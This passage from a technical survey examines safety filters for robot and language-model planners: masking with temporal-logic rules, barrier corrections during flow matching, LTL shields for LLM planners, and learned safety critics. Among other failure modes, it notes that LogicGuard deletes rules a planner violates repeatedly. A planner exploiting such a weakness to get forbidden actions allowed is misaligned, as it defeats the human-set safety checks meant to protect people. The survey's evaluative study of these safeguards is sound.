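Masking reduced SafeVLA's cost by 93% and its success rate by 4.5 percentage points. The same mask reduced FLaRe's cost by only 40%, so the benefit depends strongly on the model. The cost never reached zero, which suggests that the STL rules did not cover everything that counts as unsafe in the benchmark, or that some predictions were wrong. Without the mask, SafeVLA was no safer than FLaRe in this test, although it completed more tasks.

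### What "provably" rests on

Kapoor and colleagues state that the actions provably satisfy the rules "under assumed dynamics". This guarantee applies only to hard masking, and only if the unicycle model correctly predicts the robot's movement.

The unicycle model has no momentum, so checking one step ahead is enough. Under this model, a robot outside a forbidden region can always turn on the spot and stay outside, which means the avoidance rule has no irrecoverable states. The braking car from the first section would pass the same check until it was too late to stop. A heavy or fast robot therefore needs a filter that looks further ahead.

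The filter also requires the robot's exact position, and somebody has to define the regions and write the rules. The guarantee covers only those rules, so a robot that follows all of them can still bump into a chair that nobody marked.

The researchers tested the effect of inaccurate predictions by adding random errors to each step, typically 1 centimetre of movement (5% of a forward step) and 1 degree of rotation (3.3% of a turn). Compliance fell only slightly for all three models. The test provides little evidence about large or systematic errors, such as a wheel that always slips to one side or a map that is 30 centimetres off. The masking formula also does not specify what to do if an error pushes the robot into a forbidden region. Because the path has already broken the rule, every further action counts as a violation and the mask removes them all.

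### Why masking changes which safe path the robot takes

Even a perfect mask has a side effect, which *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed for language models. Suppose a policy chooses two actions, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads into a narrow passage, where the policy's next action is safe 10% of the time, and B leads into a wide one, where it is safe 90% of the time.

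One way to get safe behaviour is to run the unfiltered policy many times and discard every run that breaks the rule. A run starts with A and stays safe with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and starts with B and stays safe with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Of the runs that remain, 0.06 / 0.42 = 14% start with A. This is true conditioning, because it gives the policy's own behaviour restricted to the runs that are safe from start to finish.

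Step-by-step masking gives a different result. A safe action can still follow either A or B, so the mask allows both, and the robot chooses A 60% of the time. The mask then removes the unsafe options at the second step.

| First action | Policy's probability | Chance that the next action is safe | True conditioning | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 86% | 40% |

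In general, true conditioning chooses an action a in proportion to

P(a) · c(a)

where P(a) is the policy's probability for the action and c(a) is the probability that the policy's own behaviour afterwards will satisfy the rule. Masking replaces c(a) with 1 whenever a valid continuation exists, however unlikely the policy is to choose it.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings did. When masking enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, the share fell to 30%, because a string that began with 0 could only become 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the exact numbers for a model that assigns all strings equal probability. Masking produces 00000 half the time, although it is one of 17 valid strings and should appear once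 in 17 attempts.

In the robot example, both methods produce only safe runs, but in the narrow passage masking removes 90% of the policy's probability and makes the robot take actions that are unlikely under the policy. These actions can lead to situations that the policy's training did not cover, where the robot may stall, as the arm with the bag of sweets did when the filter pushed it off its usual path.

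### What a safety Q-function would fix

Now suppose that no safe action exists after A. A mask that checks only the next state allows A if its immediate result is safe. In 60% of runs, the robot then reaches a state where the mask forbids every action. Grammar-constrained decoding in language models avoids this problem because the parser also removes tokens that cannot lead to a valid text.

An accurate worst-margin Q-function does the same for a robot by giving A a negative score, so the filter can mask A before the robot takes it.

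However, such a mask doesn't remove the distortion. In the original example, A has a safe continuation, so an exact Q-function gives A a passing score and the robot still chooses it 60% of the time. The score shows that a safe continuation exists, but not how likely the policy is to choose it.

A critic that estimates the probability of failure could provide this information. If it is trained on the unfiltered policy without a discount, its score is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Multiplying each action's probability by one minus its score gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B, the same as true conditioning. But the filter must use the score as a weight. If it rejects every action with a failure probability above 0.5, the robot never chooses A, which distorts the policy in the other direction. The critic in SQRL would also need changes, because it uses a discount and learns from data that the filtered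 policy collects.

Nobody seems to have published a robot experiment that uses a learned safety Q-function to mask a model's action tokens, or one that measures this distortion. Kapoor and colleagues define true conditioning as the ideal, but their filter masks one step at a time using a simulated next state. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a worst-margin critic from camera images, but uses it only while fine-tuning the model. Across five benchmarks, it reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's. These results support training with such a critic, but do not show how well it would work as a mask.

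Park and colleagues developed a direct correction for language models, an algorithm called ASAp. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed. In the example, if the first attempt chooses A, ASAp finds that only 10% of A's continuations are valid and reduces A's weight from 1 to 0.1. The next attempt chooses A with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) = 13%. After an attempt that chooses B, the probability of choosing A becomes 14%, which is correct.

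Real outputs have far more branches. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. A language model can produce these samples for the same prompt, but a robot receives new camera images at every step, so what ASAp learns at one step may not apply to the next.

### Looking ahead with a second policy

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, come closest to masking with a safety Q-function. They wanted to enforce rules with deadlines, such as "reach a charger within 150 steps". Checking only the next state can't enforce such a rule, because no step breaks it until the deadline has passed.

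They therefore train a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. For every possible action, it simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the rule's time limit.
2. It marks the action as acceptable if the simulated path satisfies the rule.
3. It looks for new action probabilities that are as close as possible to the model's own but give zero probability to every unacceptable action.

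They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution is ordinary masking, which sets the probabilities of unacceptable actions to zero and scales up the others in proportion.

Masking therefore makes the smallest possible change at each step, but not to the whole path. In the example with A and B, step-by-step masking produces paths with a divergence of 1.42 from the policy's own paths, compared with 0.87 for true conditioning. Looking further ahead prevents dead ends but doesn't remove this distortion.

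The simulated result serves as a Q-function because it shows what happens if the robot takes an action and then acts as safely as it can. The second policy was trained with reinforcement learning, but the filter doesn't use a learned score. The filter needs a map and an accurate model of the robot's movement. If the map and model are exact and the second policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position, the robot is guaranteed to satisfy it, because the second policy's next action is always acceptable. If prediction errors leave no acceptable action, the filter executes the second policy's action anyway.

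In one demonstration, FLaRe had to find an alarm clock in a simulated home that had one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. Without any rules, it went to the bedroom. The researchers then required the robot to dock at a charger for ten steps and forbade it to enter the bedroom. It docked first, then found the clock in the bathroom.

In a larger test, the robot had to find a laptop while visiting three regions within 180 steps and staying out of two others. The researchers trained the second policy with two different methods, which they call funnel-based reward shaping and TGPO. The table shows task success rates over 200 runs:

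| Method | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Masking with the funnel-based policy | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Masking with the TGPO policy | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

Every masked run satisfied the rule and no unmodified run did, as expected, since the models had no information about the regions. SPOC, which learned only by imitation, had the largest drop in success rate, probably because the mask led it into situations that its demonstrations did not contain.

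The choice of the second policy also mattered, even though both versions satisfied the rule every time. The mask allows an action only if that policy can satisfy the rule afterwards, so with a weaker policy it can forbid actions that are fine. All runs took place in one home where nothing but the robot moved. The rule covered only the first 180 of up to 500 steps, after which the robot could search without restrictions.

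### Policies without tokens

Flow-based models such as π0 and π0.5 have no action tokens to mask. Instead, a filter can check and correct the unfinished action chunk after each refinement step, so the next step starts from the corrected version. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines flow models with control barrier functions in this way for motion planning.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the idea to π0.5, which produces ten actions at a time in ten refinement steps. After each step, their method adds up the movements in the chunk to predict where the gripper will be after every action. It then computes the clearance B to each obstacle, beyond a safety margin of 1 centimetre, and requires

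Bⱼ ≥ 0.1 · Bⱼ₋₁ for every action j in the chunk

This is the same kind of barrier-style limit that Nakamura and colleagues apply to a learned Q-function, with α = 0.1. If the chunk violates the limit, a solver takes less than a millisecond to find the smallest correction to the actions that keeps the whole chunk within it.

Checking the whole chunk makes the corrections gentler. Suppose the gripper has 14 centimetres of clearance and each of the four actions in a chunk moves it 4 centimetres closer, so the predicted clearances are 10, 6, 2 and −2 centimetres. A filter that checks one action at a time leaves the first three unchanged and cuts the fourth from 4 centimetres to 1.8. The smallest correction to the whole chunk shortens each of the four movements by about 0.6 centimetres.

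The researchers compared their method with AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* introduced, which corrects each action after the model has finished the chunk. The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, adds obstacles to simulated tabletop tasks:

| Method | No collision | Success | No collision, long tasks | Success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 12.8% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 79.6% | 43.8% |
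| Correction during refinement | 82.8% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 76.8% |

The largest difference is in success on long tasks. English and colleagues argue that corrections made after refinement push the robot further from familiar situations each time it passes an obstacle, whereas the model can adapt to corrections made during refinement. This is plausible, but their method differs from AEGIS both in correcting the chunk during refinement and in checking ten actions instead of one. Testing a filter that corrects the whole chunk after refinement would show how much each change contributes.

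The arm still collided in 17% of episodes. The method models only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can still hit obstacles, and it treats every obstacle as a sphere. On one task, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. It took the obstacle positions from the simulator, so the results do not show how well it would work with cameras. Episodes took 14% more steps on average than with AEGIS.

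*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* reports results on a physical arm. The method combines the clearances for all actions in a chunk into one smooth function and keeps that function positive during refinement. It can also enforce speed limits on the joints and reduce jerky movements. The researchers ran more than 150 trials in which the arm had to stay out of a spherical zone or above a plane that protected the table:

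| Method | Safety rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Barrier filter after generation | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Barrier during refinement | 100% | 77.4% |

The perfect safety rate is encouraging, especially on hardware. But a barrier filter applied after generation should also be able to keep the arm out of a fixed zone, so the filter's 68% safety rate may be due as much to how the researchers implemented it as to when it acts. The zones were simple shapes with known positions, and the difference in success between π0 and the new method is too small to count as an improvement.

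Other researchers argue against correcting unfinished chunks because, early in refinement, a chunk is mostly noise and its predicted path is a poor guide to where the robot will go. Yang, Jang and Han (2026), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, therefore let the model complete a path before correcting it with a barrier function. They argue that constraining the intermediate versions distorts the result and can trap the path near an obstacle. Their planner produced faster, smoother and safer paths than the alternatives they tested in mazes, locomotion and manipulation. English and colleagues point out that such planners are trained separately for each task, so the results may not carry over to a general model like π0.5.

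Both approaches can distort the robot's choices as masking does. If the initial noise leads towards a path on the left of an obstacle, the smallest correction usually keeps the path on the left, even if the model's paths on the right are safe far more often. According to the project page for barrier-enhanced flow matching, there is a mathematical bound on how far the corrected distribution can move from the target distribution. This doesn't mean that the robot picks each safe path as often as true conditioning would.

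All these barrier methods need a formula for the distance to danger. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) replaces the formula with yes-or-no answers about whether an action is feasible, and reports safer arm movements around obstacles with no loss in task performance. The method may become unreliable when the feasible region has a complicated shape, for example when a straight line between two safe actions passes through unsafe ones.

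## Constrained choice among the planned actions of an embodied agent

When a robot's planner proposes steps in words, such as "pick up the knife" or "turn on the microwave", a filter has to consider the situation and the goal, because it usually cannot judge such steps by the distance to an obstacle. The same instruction to pick up a knife is normal when the robot is about to chop vegetables and dangerous when it is about to hand the knife to a toddler.

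Planners often miss the difference between safe and dangerous ways to achieve the same goal. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In one of their tasks, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves the knife within the child's reach, whereas shutting it in a drawer is safe. The researchers gave 23 language models 1,044 difficult tasks of this kind and used a program to check every plan for danger. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous plan in more than 28%. GPT-5 had the best safety results, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous.

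Larger models improved more at planning than at avoiding danger. From the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share of plans that avoided the danger, workable or not, rose only from 41% to 52%. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to check plans for safety separately.

### Checking each step against written rules

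One way to check a plan is to write the safety rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL uses statements that are either true or false, such as "the salmon is in the freezer", and adds words for time, such as always, eventually, next and until. The rule "don't pick up the pie before putting the salmon in the freezer" becomes

not grabbed(pie) until in(salmon, freezer)

A program can convert such a formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with arrows between them. The automaton follows an arrow whenever the robot's actions change which statements are true. Some states are accepting, meaning the robot has satisfied the rule if it stops there. The filter rejects any step that leads to a state with no path to an accepting state, because the robot could then no longer satisfy the rule.

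In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built a filter of this kind for language-model planners. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. When the planner proposes a forbidden step, the filter blocks it and uses GPT-4 to explain which rule it would break. The explanation goes into the planner's prompt before the next attempt. Without it, the planner would probably propose something similar again, because blocking a step doesn't show why it was wrong.

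The researchers tested the Safety Chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. In one set of tests, the rules concerned only the order in which the agent entered rooms. In the other, they also covered objects and appliances:

| Method | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Household: success | Household: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
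| Rules in the planner's prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The same automaton blocks unsafe steps and defines what counts as a violation, so the filter should always reach 100% safety if the formulas are correct and the simulator provides exact information. The agent still completed 98% of its tasks, which is more informative than the perfect safety rate. In the room tests, translation errors in the unchecked formulas reduced success to 76% and let some violations through.

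On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the Safety Chip again reached 100% safety, with 98% success. A planner that received the rules in its prompt reached 34% safety, and with more than five rules it broke at least one every time. In three other tests, the rules made the task impossible. The robot with the Safety Chip stopped, while the other planners tried to complete the task and broke the rules.

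### Changing the planner's probabilities

*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, uses the same kind of automaton but applies constrained decoding to the planner, much like the masking of movement commands. In the paper's example, the planner writes "Goto" and picks landmark A, but the automaton shows that going to A would break a rule. The filter masks A, and the planner picks again from the other landmarks.

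SELP also uses voting in place of an expert to check the formulas. A language model paraphrases the user's command 20 times, and another translates each paraphrase into 10 formulas. A program groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and chooses the largest group. Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for robot arm commands. It removes occasional mistakes but can't correct a misreading that most of the translations share.

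The third part is fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter planner on tens of thousands of plans that were both safe and fast. They then tested it on 500 simulated tasks for the drone and 500 for the arm. Their "safety rate" counts plans that follow the rules and also complete the task, so a plan that runs out of time counts as unsafe:

| Method | Drone: safe and complete | Arm: safe and complete | Planning time, drone / arm |
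|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s / 52.3 s |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s / 3.5 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 81.4% | 10.1 s / 11.9 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s / 7.6 s |

Constrained decoding clearly helps, since removing it lowers the rate by 14 points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It is less clear that changing the probabilities works better than explaining the violation to the planner. Without fine-tuning, SELP did worse than the Safety Chip with the drone and better with the arm. The Safety Chip also used a much larger planner, GPT-4, so the difference between the methods is not the only one that could have affected these results.

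Both methods check whether the rule can still be satisfied logically, but not whether the robot can physically satisfy it. Suppose a robot has to visit the office and may not return to the hall once it has left. If the only door to the office is in the hall, a robot that goes into the kitchen first can no longer comply. The automaton still contains a path to an accepting state, because "the robot is in the office" could logically still become true. The filter therefore lets the robot enter the kitchen, which is in effect an irrecoverable state. To prevent this, the filter would need a map or a model of what each step does.

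### Letting a model write the rules

People can't write down every rule in advance, so some researchers have a language model write them. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one model as the planner and another as a critic. After a run, the critic reads the whole record and proposes LTL rules that forbid or require an action in certain conditions. For example, it may forbid an agent that has a wooden pickaxe from making another. An automaton then enforces these rules in later runs.

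On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. The critic analysed failed tasks up to twice, and the agent then tried them again. The comparison doesn't include a planner that retried its failed tasks without the critic, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the agent obtained a diamond in all five runs, up from four of five.

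These results mostly concern competence rather than safety. A failed action in Minecraft is typically one that the game doesn't permit, such as mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe, and the critic's rules were largely about avoiding wasted effort. LogicGuard also deletes a rule if the planner proposes actions that violate it too many times. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, because a bad rule could otherwise leave the agent stuck, but it would be dangerous for a safety rule, because a planner could get a forbidden action allowed by proposing it repeatedly.

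*RoboSafe* (2025) is aimed more directly at physical danger. A vision-language model looks at the scene before each step and writes short checks in Python, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. The checks cover two kinds of risk:

- Contextual risks depend on the current scene. Turning on a microwave is safe if it contains food and dangerous if it contains a metal fork. If a check detects such a risk, the filter blocks the step.
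- Temporal risks depend on what happens before or after a step, such as leaving a stove on. If the agent doesn't turn the stove off within a set number of steps, the filter inserts that action into the plan and then lets the agent continue.

The model writes the checks for contextual risks using similar situations retrieved from a memory of earlier judgements. *RoboSafe* reports a 36.8% reduction in hazardous actions compared with the leading alternatives, with task performance close to that of the unfiltered agents. Most testing took place in simulated homes, with a further demonstration on a physical robot arm.

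The Python code makes each decision easy to inspect, but the decision is only as reliable as the model's description of the scene. If the model overlooks the fork, the code will approve using the microwave. The memory can also preserve mistakes, because the system saves a new judgement if its code runs without errors, even when that code checks for the wrong thing.

### Monitoring a person whose goal is unknown

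In all these methods, the planner has an instruction, so the filter can determine the agent's goal. *VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) considers a case with no instruction. The system monitors people through first-person video, such as the view from smart glasses, and raises an alert when the wearer seems about to do something dangerous. Although it does not control a robot, it is relevant to robots because its main component is a learned safety Q-function for actions described in words.

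The system works as follows:

1. It selects up to eight frames from the video so far.
2. A vision-language model, Llama 4 Scout, infers the person's goal and predicts K possible next actions, with the most likely first. It builds each action from a fixed vocabulary of 219 verbs, 407 objects and 16 relations.
3. A program turns each prediction into a sentence about what the camera wearer does.
4. A smaller model, the safety filter, receives the latest frame, the inferred goal and one of the sentences. It writes out its reasoning and answers "Safe" or "Unsafe".
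5. The system converts "Safe" to a score of −1 and "Unsafe" to +1. A negative score therefore means safe here, the reverse of the worst-margin critics.
6. It selects one of the predicted actions and decides whether to raise an alert.

The researchers call this selection constrained decoding, but it differs from masking because the model writes all K actions in full before the system chooses among them.

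VLESA takes the goal as a separate input, so the goal doesn't have to come from video. A robot could supply the instruction it received as the goal, and its planner could supply the candidate actions. Tabbara and colleagues' robot filter also takes text, but that text states what the robot must avoid. In VLESA, the text describes a goal and an action, and the model has to infer the danger.

### How the filter learned to judge actions

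Hu and colleagues trained the filter, a version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The model writes four answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of +1 if its label is correct and −1 otherwise. GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each answer's reward. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely.

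If three of the four answers are correct, the average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.5. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Another term in the objective penalizes drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

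GRPO can also train the planner itself instead of a separate judge. *SLoSa* (2026) trains small planners for robots this way, with rewards from a formal verifier. The verifier distinguishes plans that break a safety rule from plans that are unreadable, impossible to execute or unsuccessful. VLESA has no such verifier and relies on labelled examples.

Those examples come from EgoSafety, a dataset built from first-person videos of everyday activities. The safe examples are actions that people performed. Llama 4 Scout creates each unsafe example by slightly changing a safe action so that the action breaks one of 32 written rules for robots, while the image and the goal stay the same.

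This method produces many examples cheaply, but it has three weaknesses:

- Each pair of examples has the same goal and different actions. To learn that an action's safety depends on the goal, the filter would need to see the same action with different goals. A filter that ignored the goal could in principle do well on this dataset.
- People performed all the safe actions and a model wrote all the unsafe ones. The filter may partly have learned to recognise actions that seem out of place in the image.
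- The rules cover more than danger. Some of them concern recycling, compost and avoiding waste, so an "unsafe" action may be merely untidy.

The training also explains why VLESA's score differs from those of the earlier safety critics. Their training targets include the score of the next state (a Bellman update). VLESA's filter is trained to judge one action from one image, without the next state, so any information about later consequences has to come from the model's earlier training. The model may well have learned there that oil on a hot stove can catch fire, but the filter's training does not test whether it predicts such consequences correctly.

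### What a two-valued score leaves out

The system ranks the candidates by combining their predicted likelihood with their safety score:

rank score of candidate k = (1 − k/K) + α · (−sₖ)

Here k is the candidate's place in the list, sₖ is its safety score and α is a weight, which the researchers set to 2. If any candidates are labeled "Safe", only those are eligible.

Since every safe candidate has a score of −1, the second term adds the same amount to each. With K = 3 and α = 2, safe candidates in first, second and third place score 2.67, 2.33 and 2. With α = 10, they score 10.67, 10.33 and 10. Changing α doesn't change their order, so the system always selects the most likely candidate that the filter labels safe.

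When every candidate is unsafe, the system is supposed to select the one with the lowest score. But every unsafe candidate scores +1, so the system has no basis for preferring a small spill to a serious burn. A safety margin ε also has no effect, because any threshold between −1 and +1 gives the same result. The researchers describe a "warning" level for scores between −0.3 and 0.1, but no candidate can receive a score in that range.

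A graded score would solve these problems. Developers could, for example, run the filter on the same question many times and use the share of "Unsafe" answers as the score. They would then have to test whether that share reflects how dangerous the action is.

### How well the filter detects danger

Hu and colleagues first tested the filter on EgoSafety examples that they had kept out of training. For comparison, they gave the same question to Llama 4 Scout without any extra training:

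| Filter | Accuracy | Safe actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 4 Scout | 65.1% | 95.0% | 35.1% |
| VLESA's trained filter | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.4% |

Training made a large difference, especially for unsafe actions. Oddly, Llama 4 Scout recognised only about a third of the unsafe actions, even though it had written them. It may be better at inventing dangerous actions than at recognising them, or many of its edits may not be clearly dangerous. The reported validation checks the vocabulary of each edited action, but not whether a person would consider it unsafe.

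They then tested the whole system on videos from a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. A video generator produced these clips, which last 5 to 10 seconds and are based on real injury reports. Five people marked the moment at which someone should intervene, and they agreed closely enough on 189 of the 287 videos. The test counts an intervention if the filter labels at least one of the K predicted actions unsafe at the right time:

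| Predicted actions (K) | Prompted model, exact frame | VLESA, exact frame | Prompted model, within 0.5 s | VLESA, within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 41.8% | 40.2% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 67.2% | 56.1% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 30.7% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 98.9% |

Another table in the paper gives figures for the exact frame that differ by up to about two points. The trained filter is well ahead in both tables.

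However, every video in this test leads to danger, and the test doesn't penalise alarms at other times. A system that raised an alarm at every frame would score 100%. Some of the trained filter's advantage could therefore come from labelling more actions unsafe in general.

The same problem affects the comparison with larger models. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5 intervenes correctly in about 8% of these videos, and the best model previously tested in about 56%. Those models had to identify when to intervene after seeing frames from the whole video. VLESA has an easier task because it gets another chance to raise an alarm at every frame.

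### How many false alarms to expect

The EgoSafety results allow a rough estimate of the missing false-alarm rate. The filter recognises 90.2% of safe actions, so it wrongly rejects 9.8%. Suppose a person is doing something harmless and all K predicted actions are safe. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one of them is

1 − 0.902ᴷ

This gives a false alarm in about 10% of safe moments with K = 1, 27% with K = 3 and 40% with K = 5. The system examines two frames a second, so with K = 3 it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

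The filter's errors are probably not independent, because all the predicted actions share an image and a goal. If the filter always made the same mistake on all of them, the false alarm rate would stay at 10% for every K. That is still one false alarm every five seconds on average, which few people wearing the glasses would tolerate. The rate on real video could be higher or lower, since the estimate assumes that EgoSafety is representative.

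False alarms also make the results for wider time windows harder to interpret. At two frames a second, the window of half a second on either side contains three frames, so with K = 3 the filter makes nine judgements. Under the same assumption of independence, it would raise at least one alarm 60% of the time even if nothing dangerous was happening. The reported 95.8% is well above that, but much of it could be due to chance.

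The system's own alert rule would produce far fewer false alarms than the rule in the test. As the method is described, the system raises a danger alert only if all K predicted actions are unsafe. If at least one is safe, it reports no danger and selects that action. The test counts an intervention if even one of them is unsafe, so the detection rate rises with K.

### Whether the selected actions were safer

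For the videos in which the system intervened at the exact frame, the researchers also compared the most likely predicted action with the action the system selected. The share counted as safe rose from 37.3% for the most likely actions to 78.6% for the selected ones. But the same filter selected the actions and judged their safety. Because the system selects a safe-labelled action whenever one exists, the 78.6% only measures how often the filter approved at least one of the predictions.

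The prompted model's share rose from 48.9% to 89.4%, which looks better than VLESA's result, but the model missed most of the unsafe actions in EgoSafety. Hu and colleagues attribute its high figure to its tendency to answer "Safe". By the same reasoning, their own filter's figure can't show that the selected actions were safer. Showing that would require people or a separate program to judge the selected actions without seeing the filter's answers.

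The results also depend heavily on the alert rule. In the remaining 21.4% of the interventions, the filter rejected every prediction. Interventions at the exact frame occurred in 67.2% of videos, so under its own rule the system would have raised an alert at that frame in only about 14% of all videos. In most of the other videos that the test counts as successes, the system would have suggested a safe action and reported no danger, and the person then had an accident.

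The system can also miss an unexpected accident. The filter judges only the K actions that the first model predicts, and that model can describe only what its vocabulary covers. If the first model infers the wrong goal, the filter judges the actions in the wrong context. The researchers acknowledge these limits and add that the system is too slow for fast-changing situations. For every predicted action, the filter may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its one-word answer.

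## Whether learned scores can pick the safe action among candidates

VLESA's filter both selected an action and judged whether it was safe, so its results could not show whether the selection helped. The same question arises for robots that draw several candidate actions from a policy, score each one with a learned model and execute the best. To keep such a robot safe, the model has to recognise that a situation is dangerous and also tell which candidate action is safe. A model can be good at recognising danger but useless for picking the safe candidate, and the usual test doesn't reveal this.

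### How a critic can score well without looking at the action

The usual test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the critic gives a random unsafe action from the test data a higher danger score than a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect critic gets 1.

In a hypothetical example, a robot faces three situations with four candidate actions in each. Critic A scores only the situation, so all four candidates get the same score. Critic B's scores don't indicate how dangerous a situation is, but they are higher for safe candidates than for unsafe ones in the same situation.

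| Situation | Unsafe candidates | Critic A's danger scores | Critic B's danger scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing near the gripper | 0 of 4 | 0.1 for all | 0.5 for all |
| A cup beside the gripper | 2 of 4 | 0.5 for all | 0.6 if unsafe, 0.4 if safe |
| The gripper wedged against a cup | 4 of 4 | 0.9 for all | 0.5 for all |

The six unsafe and six safe candidates form 36 pairs, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. Critic A orders 32 pairs correctly and ties on four, so its AUROC is 34/36 = 0.94. Critic B orders 20 correctly and ties on 16, so its AUROC is 28/36 = 0.78. The choice of action only matters in the second situation, where critic B always picks a safe action despite its lower AUROC, while critic A picks at random.

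The within-decision AUROC shows this because it compares only candidates for the same decision. Here it is 0.5 for critic A and 1 for critic B. Critic A could still be used in a filter that responds to danger by switching to a reliable fallback, but not in one that has to choose among the policy's own candidates.

### Ranking candidates for task success

Robotics researchers first used this kind of selection to make VLAs more competent. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) presents V-GPS, which samples up to 50 actions from a policy and executes the one with the highest Q-value. The Q-function learned from recorded demonstrations in which the last three steps earn a reward of 0 and all earlier steps earn −1, so an action scores higher the sooner it should lead to success. V-GPS only has to sample from the policy, so it needs no access to the policy's internals.

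On a real arm, V-GPS raised the success rate of the policy Octo from 24% to 44% over six tasks with 20 trials each. In a simulated task of lifting an eggplant over a wall into a basket, it raised success from 49% to 84%. Picking a candidate at random left the rate at 49%, so the gain came from the scores. But for the simulated results, the researchers reported the best of several settings for each policy, which biases these results in the method's favor.

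More candidates can make the choice worse. Nakamoto and colleagues compared their main critic, which has a conservative term much like the one in conservative safety critics, with a critic trained by a method that lacks this term. The table shows success on the eggplant task:

| Candidates | Main critic | Critic without the conservative term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 59% |
| 30 | 81% | 47% |
| 50 | 84% | 42% |
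| 100 | 63% | 35% |

As the number of candidates grows, the critic becomes more likely to badly overrate one, which the robot then executes. With 100 candidates, using the second critic was worse than using none.

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, use a much larger scoring model, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They sample a few actions from OpenVLA, an open VLA of the same size, and fit a bell curve to the movements. They then draw 16 candidates from that curve and execute the one with the highest score. The scoring model learned from 20 million pairs of actions, where the better action in each pair was the one closer to a human demonstrator's.

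On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the success rate was 60%, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% with V-GPS, over 40 trials each. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks also called LIBERO-Long, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 56.5%. Sampling and scoring take about 650 milliseconds per decision.

Closeness to a demonstration is a poor measure of safety. If a cup stands to the left of the demonstrated path, an action one centimetre too far left may knock it over, while one a centimetre too far right is harmless. Both are equally far from the demonstration, so training a score to measure closeness doesn't teach it to rank the harmless action higher.

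### Rejecting a candidate and drawing another

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks one candidate at a time. A network estimates the probability that an action chunk is valid. If the estimate is below 0.275, the policy draws another chunk, up to five in total. If all five fail, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted advantage, which measures how much better a chunk turns out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

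The training labels also come from the advantage, which a critic from an earlier round of reinforcement learning computes. Sun and colleagues lower the advantage for chunks that come shortly before a failure, such as a collision or a dropped object. They label a chunk invalid if its advantage falls below a threshold, so the label covers unproductive actions as well as dangerous ones.

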